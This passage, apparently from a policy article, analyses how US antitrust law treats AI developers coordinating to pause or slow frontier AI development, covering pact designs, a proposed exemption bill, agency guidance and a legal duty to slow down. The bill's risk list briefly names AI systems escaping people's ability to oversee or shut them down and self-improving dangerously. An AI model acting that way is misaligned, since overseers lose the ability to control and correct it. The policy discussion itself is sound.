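| Separate voluntary pauses | Only the developer, under public pressure | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Binding pact | The other developers | Probably illegal per se, as a limit on output |
| Common auditor | An auditor who has a separate contract with each developer | Unclear; the rule of reason is possible |
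| Legal requirement | The government | Lawful, because the developers are obeying a law |

Separate voluntary pauses are legally safe but have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

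A binding pact would give them that confidence, but even if it escaped the per se rule, safety would be an unpromising defence under *Professional Engineers*. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A company lawyer would still have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, including by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal agencies approve.

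The version with a common auditor may be riskier than it looks. The developers sign nothing with one another, but each knows that the auditor has the same contract with its rivals and that the scheme makes sense only if they all join, so a court could apply *Interstate Circuit* and infer an agreement. Felstead objects that one developer's failed test reduces another developer's output. A contract that let the auditor stop only the developer whose own model had failed would largely avoid this and would resemble ordinary product certification. But if A's model failed, B and C could keep working on a similar model until their own tests revealed the same danger. They would gain on A in the meantime, so A would have less reason to sign.

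Felstead argues that a pause works only if it has the features that would prove an agreement in court. A developer won't stop unless its rivals are bound to stop too, but Section 1 covers binding promises. It needs to learn when a rival's model fails a test, but a duty to notify rivals gives them sensitive information. It also needs to check that the others have stopped, and to punish them if they have not. Price cartels need monitoring and punishment for the same reason, so prosecutors look for both. Even the conditions in the Anthropic Institute's offer (an agreed trigger, an agreed end and somebody to decide disputes) would give a court the terms of the contract.

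Embedded evaluators could get around part of this problem by letting developers verify a slowdown without a contract between them. If each developer independently gives METR access and lets it publish its findings, every developer can see whether its rivals have slowed down and decide for itself what to do. American law allows competitors to watch and imitate one another, provided they do not agree to. But the arrangement includes no punishment, so any developer could speed up again the next day. The evaluators would also have to avoid suggesting a common pace to all the developers, since that would bring back the problem of the common auditor.

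In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it, with the details worked out in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, concludes that the rival would presumably have to consent, and that the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output. A promise only to stop competing could pass as OpenAI's own decision.

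### What developers already do together

Cooperation that leaves every company free to set its own pace is much less risky under competition law. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason, since access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what the other company was about to sell and roughly when. This seriously limits the safety benefit, because testing after release finds dangers that users can already exploit.

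Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that does not include SpaceXAI or any start-up. The forum has been cautious even about distillation, a threat to all its members in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made it hard for members even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

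It is less clear how much of this caution the law requires. Much of the evidence that antitrust fears prevent safety work comes from the companies, which would rather blame the law than their own rivalry, and from people who want to change the law. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption suggests that its lawyers saw room to begin. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give the companies more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. These routes probably allow shared tests and incident reports, but a joint decision to slow down would be much harder to fit within them.

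### The Schiff–Banks bill

Developers who want to go further could ask Congress for an exemption, ask the antitrust agencies for guidance, or wait for a law that requires them to slow down.

| Route | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private suits | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Senators Schiff and Banks, the Law Reform Institute | Hawley, Ferguson, most experts polled by the US Chamber of Commerce |
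| Guidance or review letters | In practice | No | Most of the same experts, RAND | Just Security thinks it insufficient |
| Legal duty to slow down | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | Amodei, Felstead | The Trump administration |

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill, S. 5105, to create an exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Two House members, one from each party, sponsored it there. The bill is still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105* (2026). Schiff and Hawley both sit on that committee.

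The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
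- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weak security that could lead to any of these or serve one of the four countries

The bill would let companies share information and help one another against these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could start the same day, without the department's approval, whereas the makers of washing machines waited more than two years for the European Commission to answer. The bill would also resolve Felstead's dilemma, because developers could put the binding terms, monitoring and penalties in the notice instead of hiding them from a court.

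To be protected, companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction against a delay likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a reckless rival catch up. A Just Security article by members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the text and supports the bill, concludes that abuse would be highly unlikely.

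The exclusive-purpose condition may be the hardest to meet. A delay that reduces a real danger can also save money or let a company that is behind catch up. If an executive welcomed either side effect in an email, a jury might decide that the purpose was not exclusive, and the companies would owe triple damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against a pact.

Some of the bill's omissions favour the companies. It forbids them to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts under cover of sharing information, but these prohibitions do not apply to agreements on delay. A judge would probably reach the same result through the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could easily make the rule explicit. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay, and no outsider has to verify that the delay is happening or that it achieves anything. The companies' notices would stay secret,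 which protects details of vulnerabilities but keeps customers from learning that their suppliers have agreed to hold products back. The bill's list of risks leaves out the job losses and other economic disruption that Amodei also worries about. The bill does not address an agreement with Chinese developers, although the Anthropic Institute wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together. It would not protect the defendants in *Buist*, since they gave no notice before September. European law would still apply to any pact that affected European customers.

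The strongest case for the bill is probably a staged release. Suppose three American developers have equally capable models for finding security flaws. Two give access only to trusted partners, so they can repair their systems first, while the third sells to everyone. A Chinese laboratory can then distil the third model, and the caution of the other two achieves little. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. All three developers would have to agree on the delay, and a court could treat that agreement as a limit on output. A staged release would also be easier to police than a slowdown in research, because it lasts a limited time and outsiders can see it happen.

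### Guidance from the agencies

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, calling them outdated. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In spring 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry on how to replace the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other organisations and scholars asked for clear rules on AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines yet. Ferguson's vote suggests he might accept them even though he distrusts exemptions.

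Guidelines could specify which kinds of joint testing and incident reporting the agencies regard as harmless, and when they would examine a pause under the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a specific plan. A response often takes months, which is a long time for engineers who have just found a flaw that also affects competitors' models. That delay would matter less for a planned 90-day wait.

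In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most wanted no exemption but welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that short-term politics would shape a statute and that it would soon be out of date, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. The Chamber chose the experts, so this was not a survey of the profession, but they came from across the political spectrum and gave strikingly consistent answers.

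One of the experts also saw the main difficulty with guidance, which is that if *Professional Engineers* forbids courts to weigh safety against competition, the agencies cannot change that by publishing a document. They can only promise not to sue. Private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue, and so could the states. A similar problem arose with cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stand in the way of companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still hesitated, and in December 2015 Congress passed the exemption on which Schiff and Banks modelled theirs, after 20 months, which would be a long delay in AI.

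A compromise would be to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that register a project with the government also pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to those that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered hazardous capability, for a limited time and subject to review. Developers would still have to defend a pause in court, which is worse for them than an exemption but protects customers more.

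### A legal duty to slow down

Felstead says the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at defined levels of danger, though it is the least likely in the near term. Such a law could include monitoring and penalties, which make a private pact so risky.

Amodei's November plan is of this kind, and it addresses some of the suspicion raised by his request for a waiver. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and that companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But expensive requirements can still hurt small competitors more than large ones, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the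 plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

Other critics object more to the companies' role than to the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

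The charge that the four leaders want a slowdown to shut out competitors is only partly convincing. A pact that slows only them gives Meta, Chinese developers and start-ups time to catch up. A slowdown protects the leaders only if it also binds their challengers or preserves the leaders' ranking. Anthropic would gain most from keeping the current ranking, but OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the idea even though they were behind. All four might still gain from spending less on the race, and from a licensing system that newcomers could not afford. The companies' motives can therefore be judged by details such as whether small developers are exempt and whether anyone outside the industry can end the slowdown.

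Under the White House accord, the companies have made commitments to the President, but no statute compels them. If they used the accord to settle on a common pace, official approval would not protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol by buying surplus supplies argued that federal officials knew of the programme and supported it. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could decide how companies obtained immunity. The companies can safely hire auditors and set up safety teams under the accord, since each does so separately. To slow down together, they would still need Congress to exempt them or to require the slowdown by law.
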